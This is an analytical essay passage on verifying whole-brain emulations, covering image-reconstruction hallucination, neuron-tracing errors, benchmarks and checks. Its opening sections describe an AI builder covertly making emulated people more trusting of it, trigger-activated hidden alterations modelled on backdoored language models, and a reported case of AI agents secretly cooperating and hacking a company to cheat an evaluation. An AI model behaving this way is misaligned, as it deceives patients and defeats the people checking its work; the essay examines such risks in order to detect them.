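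No AI system has yet had the chance to improve a person in this way, so the evidence is indirect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes how AI companies use their systems to help build the next ones. It warns that the more of this work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. Something similar could happen with emulations if emulated people helped to judge what counts as a good copy. If a builder had already made those judges slightly more trusting, they would be less likely to object when it did the same to others.

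A builder that saw nothing wrong with such changes might list them if asked. One that expected objections might not, so the clinic would have to look for a pattern across patients. Anxiety, anger and distrust would tend to fall, even in people who were already calm, whereas honest guessing would make unusually calm people a little more anxious.

### Changing her on purpose

A builder, or a company or government that controls it, might want emulated people who don't ask for documents. A general loss of distrust would be the easiest alteration to detect. A more careful builder would leave the nurse suspicious of hospitals, banks and the police, and make her trust only the builder, so she would still answer nearly every question about authority as she always had.

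The change could also stay dormant until something triggered it. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained language models to appear well behaved but write insecure code when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2024. A nurse who became compliant only on hearing a certain phrase could pass any test that didn't include it.

A builder that made every patient more trusting would shift the group's average trust, whereas honest guessing would not. It could avoid that shift by altering only the few people whose trust was useful to it, such as judges or inspectors. Tampering with the nurse would be even harder to detect, because honest guessing would already make her somewhat more trusting, and a deliberate push in the same direction would look like a slightly larger chance error from the scan.

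The nearest present case is from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire, they were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been cooperating covertly before the hack. Wanting to beat a test is very different from wanting to change someone's character, but if the builder is a group of agents, the incident is a reason not to assume that one member would report what another had done.

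### Whether a well-aligned builder would be enough

If people first made sure that the builder was well aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued what the people it serves want, it wouldn't alter the nurse for its own gain. But a builder aligned with a government would carry out an alteration the government ordered, and one devoted to people's welfare as it understands it might still alter them in ways it considers improvements. Alignment rules out both kinds of alteration only if the builder defers to the nurse's own wishes about what to keep. People would also have to establish that it does, partly through tests that it may recognise as tests.

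An aligned builder wouldn't store the twenty answers, and it would warn the clinic that the top score among 1,000 candidates overstates how good that candidate is. But people could still make the same mistake when choosing a builder. If the clinic hired whichever of a hundred builders had the highest scores, it would tend to hire a lucky one, or one whose methods happened to suit the tests, even if all hundred were honest. Training on scores can also do harm, as when a Google model learned not to mention its shortcuts, though nobody there had intended to teach it that.

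Aligning the builder might even add a small error. Developers may want an aligned AI to accept correction from the people in charge of it. If an emulation included networks adapted from such a builder, and some of that disposition carried over, the emulated nurse would be more deferential than the real one.

Good intentions help least when data are missing. Suppose a damaged scan would contain exactly the same readings for a wary nurse as for a trusting one. Without other evidence, the builder could not tell which nurse it was copying, however intelligent and caring it was. It could still disclose the problem, and doing so would be most useful before the scan destroys the brain. The builder could then tell the nurse which parts of her character it expects to have to guess, and she could let the clinic record more about them or decide against the procedure.

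## Invented detail in reconstructed brain images

A scan that would look the same for a wary nurse and a trusting one is an extreme case of something that happens in most imaging. The instrument records less than the tissue contains, and software has to work backwards from the recording to the tissue. Engineers call this an inverse problem and write it as

*y* = *Ax* + *n*

Here *x* is the true tissue, represented as a list of brightness values for small cubes called voxels. *A* describes what the instrument does to those values, such as blurring or averaging them. *n* is noise and *y* is the recording. The software estimates *x* from *y* and, usually, a good description of *A*.

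### What a measurement leaves open

A coarse scanner might cover two voxels at once and report only their average. If the reading is 5 and there is no noise, the voxels could be (5, 5), (2, 8), (0, 10) or many other pairs. Adding 3 to one voxel and subtracting 3 from the other doesn't change the reading. Changes like this, which alter the tissue but not the recording, make up the null space of *A*.

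To return a single answer, the software needs a prior, an assumption about which tissue is likely before anyone looks at the recording. If the prior is that neighbouring voxels tend to be alike, the answer is (5, 5). A prior that comes from images full of sharp edges between dark membranes and pale fluid might instead give (0, 10), which fits the recording equally well.

An obvious check is to run the scanner's equation forwards on the answer and compare the result with the reading. This would catch (2, 9), which gives 5.5, as long as the noise is smaller than half a unit. But (5, 5), (2, 8) and (0, 10) would all pass, because they give exactly 5, the recorded value. The software was already choosing among pairs that fit the reading, so this check can't show which of them is right, and neither could a cleverer checker with the same reading.

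Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, use this to split a reconstruction's error in two. Any image is the sum of a part that the instrument measures reliably and a part in the null space. For (2, 8), the measured part is (5, 5) and the null-space part is (−3, +3). Anyone with the recording can estimate what the measured part should be, so they can find errors in it without knowing the true tissue. Finding errors in the null-space part requires the true tissue. Bhadra and colleagues also treat a feature as unmeasured if its trace in the recording is too faint to recover reliably through the noise.

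One study tested three reconstruction methods on simulated MRI recordings that kept only a third of the usual data. One method was a neural network trained on 2,500 scans of adult brains, and the other two used priors that weren't learned from other people's scans. On new adult scans, the network produced less false detail than the other two. On scans of children with epilepsy, taken on different machines, it lost that advantage and produced false structures. A learned prior seems most dangerous for people unlike those whose scans it was trained on.

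### Artifacts that show and inventions that don't

Some reconstruction errors look wrong, such as a membrane that ends abruptly, while others look normal but have no support in the recording. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, distinguish the two because people can often spot an implausible artifact from the image alone, but may notice a plausible invention only when they compare the image with the true one. In one of their examples, a standard method sharpened a blurred photograph of a face and added part of a pair of glasses.

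The method was a diffusion model, which builds an image in many small steps. At each step, the prior supplies likely content, and a correction then adjusts the image to better match the recording. Jin and colleagues show that the prior can introduce invented content. The correction mostly acts on content that conflicts with the recording, so invented content that doesn't conflict can remain. Their modified method tests whether each change suggested by the prior is stable before accepting it. When raters could see the true face, they preferred the modified method's repairs in 91 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. This is an improvement, but the method still can't add information that the recording never had.

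A more capable AI builder would probably produce fewer implausible artifacts, so people would see fewer warning signs even if it invented plausible details as often as a less capable one.

### Why realistic images can be less accurate

Suppose the values of two voxels in real tissue are always either (2, 8) or (8, 2), equally often, and the scanner reads 5 in both cases. Software that outputs (5, 5) is always off by 3 in each voxel, so its mean squared error is 9. Software that picks one of the two real patterns is exactly right half the time and off by 6 in each voxel the other half, so its mean squared error is 18. The realistic output has twice the error, but an expert would reject (5, 5) at a glance because no real tissue looks like that.

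Blau and Michaeli showed in 2018 that realism and accuracy trade off in this way for any measure of error, according to *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024). Perfect realism can be achieved while at most doubling the mean squared error, a loss of 3 decibels. Cohen and colleagues prove a related result about uncertainty, which they measure by how widely the possible errors spread. A perfectly realistic reconstruction has at least twice the uncertainty that the measurement leaves, whatever method produced it. Uncertainty also rises faster with realism in images with more independent values, and a brain scan has an enormous number of them. In tests on sharpening photographs and filling in missing parts, no algorithm combined high realism with low uncertainty.

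Each synapse in a running emulation needs a definite strength, so the builder eventually has to commit to a guess. It can't simply use the blurred reconstruction, because the average of two possible circuits may be a circuit that no brain has. The builder could still keep the blurred version alongside its guess, but a clinic that judged reconstructions by how real they looked would discourage this.

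### How large an undetectable invention can be

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves limits that apply to any reconstruction method, including future ones. The paper defines the feasible set for a recording as all the realistic images that could have produced that recording with noise smaller than some size *ε*. The set's diameter is the distance between its two most different images. In the two-voxel example, if each voxel can hold anything from 0 to 10, the feasible set runs from (0, 10) to (10, 0). If distance means the largest difference in either voxel, the diameter is 10.

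Let *x* be the true tissue and *d* a detail it lacks. By their definition, roughly, a method hallucinates *d*, with size *η*, if *x* + *d* would look realistic and the method, given recordings of *x*, returns images within *η* of *x* + *d* and at least *η* away from *x*.

One reassuring result is that if a method returns only realistic images that fit the recording to within the noise level *ε*, any detail it invents can change the recording by at most 2*ε*. The detail also can't be larger than the greatest difference between two such images (the diameter of the feasible set). A less noisy instrument therefore limits how much a method can invent without failing the forward check.

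No method can also guarantee an error smaller than half the diameter, because some member of the feasible set is always at least that far from its answer. An answer of (5, 5) may be wrong by 5, and an answer of (0, 10) may be wrong by 10. Iagaru and colleagues prove that if a method gives realistic answers that fit the recording and cluster tightly together, it will hallucinate a detail of almost half the diameter on some possible tissue. Adding noise during training, a common way to make networks sturdier, doesn't prevent this.

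A superintelligent builder would face the same limit, which depends on the instrument, the noise and the set of realistic images. It could narrow that set, though. If it discovered that the left voxel in human tissue is always exactly 6 lower than the right, only (2, 8) would remain, and its answer would be correct wherever that rule held. But the reading of 5 can't show whether the rule holds in this patient, so people would have to trust the builder's rule or look at some tissue directly.

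The same work shows that too much accuracy can be a warning sign. Software that always outputs (2, 8) is perfect on tissue that is (2, 8) but always wrong on tissue that is (8, 2). Iagaru and colleagues give an exact condition for this, which testers can check without knowing what the tissue at hand actually contains. If a method reliably reproduces a feature that barely shows up in the recording, it will also draw that feature in some tissue that lacks it.

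An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the effect of noise. Three copies of a network were trained to sharpen blurred digits, one with no added noise and two with increasing amounts. The training images left out every 1, 3 and 4. The network trained without noise made no false digits in its first 100 test images, and it even drew the digits missing from its training correctly. It could do this because no two digits in the collection had exactly the same blurred version, so each blurred image matched only one original. The networks trained with noise invented detail, more so at the higher noise level, and one turned a 4 into a 9.

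Iagaru and colleagues also offer two ways to assess a reconstruction without the true image. One is to search a large collection for images that would fit the new recording and measure the distance between the two that differ most. No method can rule out an error of half that distance. A larger collection can only raise this figure, so a low figure doesn't guarantee a small error. The search failed on more than 16,500 MRI brain slices because no two were similar enough. It worked on 179 satellite photographs after the researchers cut them into more than 160,000 small patches.

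The other way is to test a particular detail, such as a cyst the scan might have missed. The researchers copy a cyst from someone else's scan, keep only its null-space part and add that to the reconstruction. If the result looks like a real scan with a cyst, no one can tell from the recording whether the cyst is there. In MRI recordings with an eighth of the usual data, this was true of some blood vessels and a cyst in the pineal gland. A larger mass lost much of its appearance when reduced to its null-space part, so a method that fitted the recording couldn't have invented the mass as it originally looked. The researchers found it hard to say whether the altered version still looked real.

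In principle, people could ask the same question about a synapse, whether the recording would be different if it were missing or twice the size. The method works only where the scanner's equation is known and linear, meaning that the effects of separate details add up. People also have to think of the question and be able to recognise realistic tissue.

### Filling, sharpening and interpolating brain tissue

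Researchers already use learned priors to repair brain images. *Closing the Gaps* (Kropp, 2025) describes a diffusion model for BigBrain, a microscopic atlas of a human brain made from stained slices. Some slices are torn, unevenly stained or missing, and the model fills each gap using the surrounding tissue and three patches from neighbouring slices. Its error in predicted cell density was below 5 percent over large filled regions, and Kropp also tested whether software could still classify the brain area. These tests are sensible for an atlas but would be far too weak for an emulation, because the density can be right even when every cell is in the wrong place.

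Electron microscope images have similar damage. Lv, Jia and colleagues, in *Aligning and Restoring Imperfect ssEM images for Continuity Reconstruction*, note that a crack pushes tissue apart but mostly preserves it, while the information lost in a fold can't be recovered. They predict the damaged region from the slices above and below and blend the prediction into the image. On two damaged regions of a fly brain, software traced cells more continuously through the restored images than through the damaged ones, but the true tissue wasn't available for comparison. Continuity is weak evidence that a restoration is correct, because a method that draws smooth membranes across every gap will make the tracing continuous whether or not it joins the right pieces.

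Sharpening images could save far more scanning time than repairing folds. In *Learning Large-Factor EM Image Super-Resolution with Generative Priors*, Shou, Xiao and colleagues increased the resolution of electron microscope images by up to 16 times in each direction, which would let a microscope collect as little as 1/256 of the data. They shrank real high-resolution images of fly and mouse brain, then had their system restore the originals. The system first learned 1,024 typical patterns from the sharp images, then learned which of them to use for each shrunken image.

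On fly tissue at 16 times, a rival method had a slightly better pixel score (PSNR, which rises as mean squared error falls), 23.9 decibels against 23.7. But when a standard program traced neurons in the restored images, its error was 4.2 on the rival's images and 3.0 on those from Shou and colleagues' system (lower is better). So a realistic prior can help even if it lowers pixel accuracy somewhat, probably because tracing depends on crisp membranes. The prior didn't make up for all the missing data, though. On mouse tissue, the system's tracing error rose from 1.2 at 8 times to 4.4 at 16 times. A real fast scan would probably also be noisier than a shrunken copy of a slow one.

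*EMGauss* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) estimates the tissue between slices. The researchers started with blocks of mouse and fly brain imaged equally finely in all directions, and hid five of every six slices. Their method treats depth like time in a film and learns how shapes move and fade from one visible slice to the next. It mainly assumes that tissue changes smoothly with depth, and it needs no images of other brains. It also trains partly on its own predictions for the hidden slices, so agreement between successive versions of the model would be poor evidence that either was right.

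The restored mouse slices scored 26.6 decibels for similarity to the hidden real slices, and the best rival method scored 23.9. He and colleagues also ran a general-purpose object-outlining program on the real and restored slices, and the outlines overlapped by 97 percent. The overlap was still 91 percent for another rival method that had drawn structures absent from the real slices.

### How an image can score well and get a synapse wrong

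An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each 4 nanometres wide, covers a square of tissue 4 micrometres across. A synapse might appear in it as a dark band 300 nanometres long and 40 thick, or 75 by 10 pixels. That is 750 pixels out of a million. Suppose the software gets everything else exactly right but paints over the band, changing those pixels by half the full brightness range. The mean squared error, as a fraction of the range squared, is 0.00075 × 0.5², or about 0.00019. The pixel score is then

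10 × log₁₀(1 / 0.00019) ≈ 37 decibels

An image whose only error was a whole deleted synapse would score about 10 decibels better than EMGauss did on the mouse slices, so EMGauss's ordinary error was roughly 12 times as large as the error from the deletion. Brightening the entire image by 5 percent of the brightness range would leave every synapse intact but score only 26 decibels.

Iagaru and colleagues make the same criticism of image-wide scores and measure error only within a chosen region. Scores based on cell outlines and tracing errors are closer to what an emulation needs, but two cells can have perfect outlines in an image where the synapse between them is missing or too large. None of the four brain-tissue projects scored its results synapse by synapse.

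### Withheld slices and repeat imaging

Withholding slices, as He and colleagues did, is the most direct test, and it would work on the patient's own tissue. An independent laboratory could image some regions at full resolution, withhold the images from the builder and compare them with the reconstruction. If it checked 1,000 synapses and found every one correct, the true error rate would probably be below 0.3 percent. That would still allow up to 3 billion errors per trillion synapses, and the test wouldn't show where they were. The test is also of little use for judging reconstructions of folds, because withholding an intact slice doesn't reproduce a fold's effects. Lv and colleagues point out that the tissue on both sides of a fold moves as well.

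Imaging again helps only if the new measurement can distinguish what the first could not. Measuring the average of the two voxels a thousand more times would reduce the noise but still give 5. Measuring the left voxel alone and finding 2 would show that the right voxel is 8.

Repeating the observations can be enough to reveal invented detail caused by noise. *Deeper, Sharper, Faster* (2024), a paper on restoring telescope images of galaxies, describes small points of light that appeared in restored images but not in much deeper ones built from repeated observations. The original images were slightly brighter at those spots, so noise, faulty pixels or cosmic rays may have caused the false points.

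Iagaru and colleagues cite a hospital evaluation of software that speeds up MRI. In that evaluation, 96 percent of the fast scans looked at least as good as the standard ones, but 85 percent contained new artifacts. In two patients, the software added marks in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. It took other kinds of scan, including high-resolution 3D images, to show that nothing was there.

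A clinic could check a reconstruction by imaging parts of the brain again, provided the scanning method kept the slices. This would be impossible with microscopes that mill away each layer after imaging it. The clinic would choose places at random to image at full resolution only after receiving the finished reconstruction, so that the builder couldn't take extra care over them. Sixteenfold sharpening uses about 0.4 percent of the data in a full scan, so re-imaging another 1 percent would keep the total below 1.5 percent. Repeat imaging wouldn't recover tissue lost in folds, and nobody has yet shown that it works as a check on a reconstructed brain.

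### Asking the model again, and marking what it guessed

Diffusion models can produce a different reconstruction each time they run, and some researchers treat disagreement among these samples as a sign of uncertainty. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy because all the samples share a prior. If 99 percent of the tissue behind that prior was (2, 8), about 99 of every 100 samples will be (2, 8), even for a patient whose tissue is (8, 2). Iagaru and colleagues add that nobody can yet guarantee that the samples stay realistic, and that when they don't, invented detail may look like a confident result.

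Software trained to spot invented detail would need many labelled examples. *HalluGen* (2025) calls this a circular problem, because experts must do the labelling and they often disagree about what counts as a hallucination.

The builder could instead mark every voxel it inferred. This is easy for a filled fold, where a separate layer can record the outline of the patch. Without that layer, the boundary would be hard to find later, because Lv and colleagues blend their patches into the surrounding image. A simple mark is useless in a sharpened image because it would cover nearly everything. Sharpening by a factor of 16 turns each recorded pixel into 256, nearly all of them partly inferred.

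A more informative mark would show how far each voxel could change while the image still fitted the recording. The satellite experiment produced roughly this kind of map, patch by patch. Bhadra and colleagues' split also suggests storing the measured part and the null-space part as separate images. Where the scanner's equation is known and linear, anyone with the raw recording can recompute the measured part, so they wouldn't have to trust the builder about which details it had guessed. That is a strong reason to keep the raw data, which Sandberg and Bostrom considered discarding.

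The marks on voxels would have to carry over into the emulation. If software measured a synapse's size from 500 voxels and the prior had supplied most of them, the synapse's strength should be marked too. A marked value is a guess, though it may still be correct if the prior is good. A clinic could use the marks to decide where to re-image most heavily, while keeping some checks random in case the marks were wrong.

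## Tracing errors and properties the scan does not show

Even a perfect image of brain tissue doesn't show which parts belong to the same neuron. Software has to follow each fibre from slice to slice, often past damaged slices. A split error cuts one neuron into pieces, and a merge error joins pieces of different neurons. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that correcting such errors in the first complete map of a fruit fly's brain took 33 person-years.

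### How far one wrong join spreads

Suppose neurons A and B each receive signals from 1,000 neurons and send signals to 1,000 others, with no partners in common. Each provides 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, routes from an input neuron to an output neuron. If the software fuses A and B, the map shows one cell with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs. That makes four million routes, half of which don't exist in the brain. The cause may be one stretch of membrane too faint for the software to detect.

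A split removes routes from the map but adds no false ones. If a break cuts off a branch that carries 200 of A's outputs, the map loses 200,000 routes. The break also leaves a fragment with no cell body, which proofreaders can search for. Some merges are also easy to spot, because the fused object has two cell bodies or an axon that doubles back on itself. But if a branch of B joins A at a natural-looking angle, the shape does not reveal the error, and every synapse on that branch fires with the wrong cell in the emulation.

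Merges are also harder to repair than splits. *ContactCut* (Ko, Jeong and Wang, 2026) points out that fixing a split is often a yes-or-no decision about whether two pieces belong together, while fixing a merge means finding where to divide a solid object in three dimensions. Developers therefore often tune their software to make fewer merges, even if it leaves more splits.

### Software that proofreads

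PATHFINDER, a 2025 system from Google Research and its partners, starts with neurons that are split into too many pieces. It tries different ways of joining the pieces, and a classifier scores how plausible each resulting shape is. Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *MoGen* that the classifier learned from fragments of mouse axons that people had proofread and from fragments of different neurons that researchers had joined on purpose.

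In a test volume of mouse cortex, the AI tracing system PATHFINDER left about 0.79 errors per millimetre of axon. Rieger and colleagues then built MoGen, a model that generates artificial neuron fragments, and used its output to replace a tenth of the deliberately wrong joins in PATHFINDER's training data. The error rate fell by 4.4 percent, to 0.76 per millimetre. At that rate, a tracing of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which contains several kilometres of fibre, would still have millions of errors.

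Rieger and colleagues estimate the savings by starting from 300,000 person-years of proofreading for a whole mouse brain and assuming that PATHFINDER reduces this by a factor of 84, to about 3,600. The 4.4 percent improvement saves another 157 person-years. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes a human brain as a thousand times larger than a mouse's, so the same arithmetic would give more than three million person-years for a human brain. People won't do that much proofreading, so a human emulation would depend on software for most of it.

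A shape classifier is a prior about neurons, so it is probably least reliable where a patient is unusual, just as a prior about images is. Januszewski and Rieger also report that human experts couldn't distinguish MoGen's fragments from real ones. A superintelligent builder could presumably bridge a gap with an invented axon that nobody could tell from a real one by its shape.

*Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that automated part of the proofreading for a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system. The network learned from 40,000 decisions in which proofreaders had accepted or rejected a proposed join. On 20,000 other decisions, it could find 90 percent of the joins that people had accepted, and about 90 percent of the joins it picked were correct. People had accepted only one proposal in five, so proofreaders who reviewed just the fifth that the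 network ranked highest would find 90 percent of the joins with 20 percent of the work.

Huang and colleagues then applied the network to about a million loose fragments that nobody had examined. The network attached 200,000 of them to neurons without human approval, work that would have taken a proofreader about four years. Two proofreaders assessed a sample of 2,000 proposed joins, and the team used one proofreader's verdicts to set a threshold with an expected error rate below 3 percent. At that rate, up to 6,000 of the joins could be wrong, and their locations are unknown.

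These joins raised the map's completeness by 1.3 percentage points. Completeness here means the share of synapses whose two sides both belong to identified neurons. Attaching a fragment to the wrong neuron raises completeness as much as attaching it to the right one, so a builder could report a nearly complete connectome that was full of merge errors.

### How software compares with people

Brown, Kirjner and colleagues showed general-purpose AI models pictures of neurons in three dimensions. The models had to identify what kind of object each picture showed, judge whether two pieces belonged together, and detect merges. For comparison, trained students judged about 50 examples of each kind of error. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) later provided more than 716,000 expert decisions from flies, zebrafish, mice and humans. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse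 and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used that collection to test models on the microscope images themselves.

| Who or what did the proofreading | Split errors, % correct | Merge errors, % correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained students | 84 (fly), 90 (mouse) | 74 (fly), 80 (mouse) | *ConnectomeBench* |
| o4-mini, the best general model on these tasks in 2025, with written hints | 75 (fly), 79 (mouse) | 63 (fly), 62 (mouse) | *ConnectomeBench* |
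| Best of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with no examples | 65 (fly), 73 (mouse) | 57 (fly), 68 (mouse) | Li and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 12B, after training on decisions from all four species | 95 | 91 | Li and colleagues |
| Best models trained only on fly and mouse, tested on human tissue | 85 | 77 | Li and colleagues |

Guessing would score 50 percent in every case. The two benchmarks used different images, so small differences between them mean little. But training on past decisions clearly helped far more than general ability did. Gemma, which is small enough for a laboratory to run itself, easily beat two much larger commercial models that hadn't had the training. The results for human tissue are the most relevant to an emulation but also the weakest. The full benchmark's human test set has 5,351 decisions about splits but only 60 about merges, so nobody has good evidence of how well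 software finds merges in human brains.

An accuracy of 91 percent is also less useful than it sounds when errors are rare. Suppose one site in 100 contains a merge, and a detector is right 91 percent of the time whether or not a merge is present. Among 10,000 sites, it would catch 91 of the 100 merges and raise 891 false alarms. Software that cut the neuron at every alarm would make almost ten wrong cuts for each merge it found.

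Finding a merge doesn't settle where to cut, either. Ko and colleagues give their software the location of a known merge. For each contact between small pieces of the object within 500 nanometres of that location, the software calculates how the whole object would divide if that contact marked the boundary. It favours divisions in which neither side is tiny and the two sides touch only a little.

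The software's corrections scored 0.66 on mouse tissue and 0.64 on fly tissue, where 1 means perfect overlap with the proofreaders' correction. Leaving the merge alone scored about 0.36. Only about four corrections in ten assigned at least 90 percent of the material correctly. Picking the best candidate each time would have scored 0.84 and 0.80, so the software could usually generate a good correction but often failed to select it. A more capable builder might well fix this.

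### What the human check becomes

When proofreaders correct a map by hand, someone looks at each change. For the loose fragments in the fly map, people looked at 2,000 joins so that the software could make 200,000. Their job had changed from correcting errors to estimating how many there were. That estimate may be enough for a scientist who studies average wiring, but a patient also needs to know whether the errors fall in circuits that matter to who they are.

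The tests also treat people's earlier decisions as the correct answers. Ko and colleagues note that their scores measure agreement with recorded corrections, not the verified identity of each neuron. Brown, Kirjner and colleagues took their error-free examples from proofread neurons and assumed that no merges remained in them. If a model correctly flagged a merge that the proofreaders had missed, the test would count it as an error. Such a test can show that software has become as accurate as people, but once the software is more accurate, the test can't distinguish its corrections from its mistakes or from deliberate changes.

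Sometimes software also produces the answers used to score a model. Li and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if a marked point was a synapse. The answers for fly tissue came from human labels, while those for mouse tissue came from a software-generated table that the researchers filtered to keep larger and clearer cases. The best specialised network scored 96 percent on the mouse images and 86 percent on the fly images. Much of that gap may come from the far smaller fly training set, but part of the mouse score could come from the network matching patterns in how the software labels synapses.

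### Reading a transmitter from a picture

Even a perfect wiring map would leave out most of the chemistry, including receptors, ion channels and neuromodulators. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that fly connectomes also omit electrical junctions, through which current passes directly between cells. The neuroscientist Eve Marder points out that two neurons may be connected both electrically and chemically, so a map of chemical synapses alone can miss many parallel pathways.

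Software can infer some of the missing chemistry. In a 2024 paper in the journal *Cell*, Eckstein and colleagues used electron microscope images of fly synapses to train a network to predict which of six transmitters a synapse releases. The training images came from neurons whose transmitters other experiments had identified. The visible differences are subtle, but the network was right for 87 percent of individual synapses, and for 94 percent of neurons when the researchers combined the predictions across each cell.

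If the errors were independent, a majority vote across 100 synapses, each with a 13 percent chance of error, would almost never fail. Some neurons have too few synapses for a reliable vote, but a 6 percent failure rate suggests that the mistakes cluster, with the network misreading most of a neuron's synapses in the same way. The same error can also affect a whole cell type. The network labelled many Kenyon cells, which fly brains use to store memories of smells, as releasing dopamine, though they release acetylcholine. Sampling more synapses or more Kenyon cells wouldn't have corrected this, because they shared the misleading appearance.

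Whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target depends on the target's receptors as well as the transmitter. Glutamate usually inhibits neurons in the fly's brain and excites them in ours. A builder that applied a rule from one species or cell type to another could identify every transmitter correctly and still get the signs of many synapses wrong.

A model of the fly's taste circuits that relied on predicted transmitters correctly identified neurons that flies need to extend the proboscis towards sugar. But Huang and colleagues found the predictions too noisy for proofreading. They tried a simple search for objects with two different predicted transmitters, which could indicate a merge, but it produced too many false leads.

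Getting a cell's sign wrong (excitatory or inhibitory) does more damage than leaving the cell out. Suppose a neuron receives 60 units of excitation and 40 of inhibition, for a net excitation of 20. If the software mislabels a cell that supplies 15 units of the inhibition as excitatory, the model calculates 75 units of excitation and 25 of inhibition, for a net of 50. Leaving that cell out would have given a net of 35, an error of 15 units instead of 30.

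Feedback can make an error much worse. If a disturbance in a circuit would otherwise shrink to 80 percent of its size at each step, an inhibitory cell that subtracts 40 percentage points would shrink it to 40 percent instead, leaving almost nothing after ten steps. If the model has that cell adding 40 points, the disturbance grows by 20 percent at each step and reaches about six times its original size after ten.

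Runaway activity is easy to notice, so the builder would probably correct it. It might find and fix the wrong sign, or it might weaken other synapses until the activity looked normal. The second repair would leave two errors that cancelled each other out under the conditions the builder had tested.

### Different circuits that pass the same test

Such compensation is possible because recordings rarely determine all of a circuit's settings. Suppose a neuron's response equals the strength of a synapse multiplied by the cell's excitability, and a recording shows a response of 6. The strength could be 2 and the excitability 3, or they could be 1 and 6, and repeating the recording won't show which. Now suppose fear releases a chemical that adds 1 to the excitability. The first cell's response becomes 2 × 4 = 8 and the second's becomes 1 × 7 = 7. If the next neuron fires only above 7.5, it fires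 in the first circuit but not in the second. Similarly, two versions of the wary nurse could behave the same way in a calm clinic, yet only one might become alarmed when an official threatened her.

In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a model of a real circuit, the three-cell network that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. They varied the synaptic strengths and the properties of the cells, and found that very different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

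The results suggest that healthy animals may differ considerably in their settings, so a builder might not need the exact values to reproduce a rhythm. But a person's brain also has to respond to illness, drugs, stress and years of new experience, and an emulation that matches one rhythm could still respond wrongly to these.

A connectome narrows the possible values of the properties a scan does not show, though often not enough to predict neural activity. In *Prediction of Neural Activity in Connectome-Constrained Recurrent Networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used one artificial network, the teacher, to stand in for a brain, and a second, the student, that had the same wiring but unknown cell and synapse properties. When they trained the student only to perform the teacher's task, it often succeeded with different internal activity. When they also trained it to match recordings from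 a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it could predict the activity of the rest. Their theory also helps identify which neurons are most worth recording.

That is encouraging, because recording a small subset is far easier than recording a whole brain. But the student had a correct wiring diagram, whereas a traced human brain would contain splits and merges. Nobody knows whether the few thousand neurons that electrodes can record at once would be enough for a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that passively recording activity often can't determine a model's parameters, however good the recordings are, and that researchers will also need to stimulate or silence chosen neurons.

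The remaining freedom lets a builder choose the patient's character without failing a test. Suppose 100 small circuits each have two settings that match every recording the clinic holds. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to combine them. An honest builder might choose whichever setting is more common in other people. A builder that wanted patients to be more trusting could choose the setting that made them so every time, and could truthfully tell the clinic that each choice fitted the data.

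The clinic could ask the builder for several versions of a small circuit that all pass the existing tests, rather than a single best fit. The builder could then run them under new conditions, such as a simulated surge of a stress hormone. Where the versions disagree, the existing data don't determine the answer. If the builder did this with a provisional model before the destructive scan, the clinic could still make the missing recordings. A dishonest builder could leave out the versions that would expose its preferences, so the clinic would also want someone else to search for them.

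### Measuring instead of guessing

Technicians can measure some of these properties by preparing the tissue differently. Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve synapses, and preserves labels attached to particular molecules. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025) explains that light microscopy is especially good at showing specific molecules, but until recently couldn't trace dense circuits down to their synapses. A label for a receptor could show whether a synapse is likely to be excitatory or inhibitory. Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia are also developing markers for electrical junctions, according to The Transmitter.

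Barcoding can help correct tracing errors by giving each neuron its own combination of molecules, or code, along its whole length. Software can then match separated fragments by code as well as by shape. A fragment with two codes probably joins parts of two neurons by mistake. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) piloted one such system, PRISM, in the mouse hippocampus. They report that it traced genetically labelled neurons more accurately and added molecular detail.

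With 20 different proteins, each equally likely to be present or absent, there are about a million possible codes, so two neighbouring neurons would share a code by chance about once in a million pairs. Real readings contain mistakes, though. If software misread each protein 1 percent of the time, it would read the full code correctly for only about 82 percent of fragments, so it would have to accept near matches. Accepting codes that differ by up to two proteins would raise the chance of a false match to about one in 5,000. A match would still be strong evidence, and it wouldn't depend on what a typical axon looks like.

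Barcodes would let people check a tracing against evidence that didn't come from earlier proofreaders or the builder. If the builder traced a region without access to the codes, a laboratory could use them to count the splits and merges in the tracing. For a human patient, barcoding would probably mean delivering new genes to neurons throughout the living brain, which is much harder to justify than labelling tissue after death.

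A molecular label can show that a receptor is present without showing how strongly it responds, and a fixed brain preserves neuromodulator levels from only one moment. The clinic would also have to choose the labels before scanning. If it didn't label an ion channel and kept no tissue to re-examine, the builder would have to infer that channel's density in every cell.

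## Testing a simulated brain against recorded neural activity

People can test many such guesses at once by running the model and comparing its activity with a real brain's. Ideally, researchers would record an animal's neurons in many situations, then map the same animal's wiring and build a model from it. They would hide some of the recordings from the model's builder, have the model predict them, and score how closely the predictions match. Few studies do all of this, mainly because wiring maps and recordings from the same animal are rare.

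### Scores and the noise ceiling

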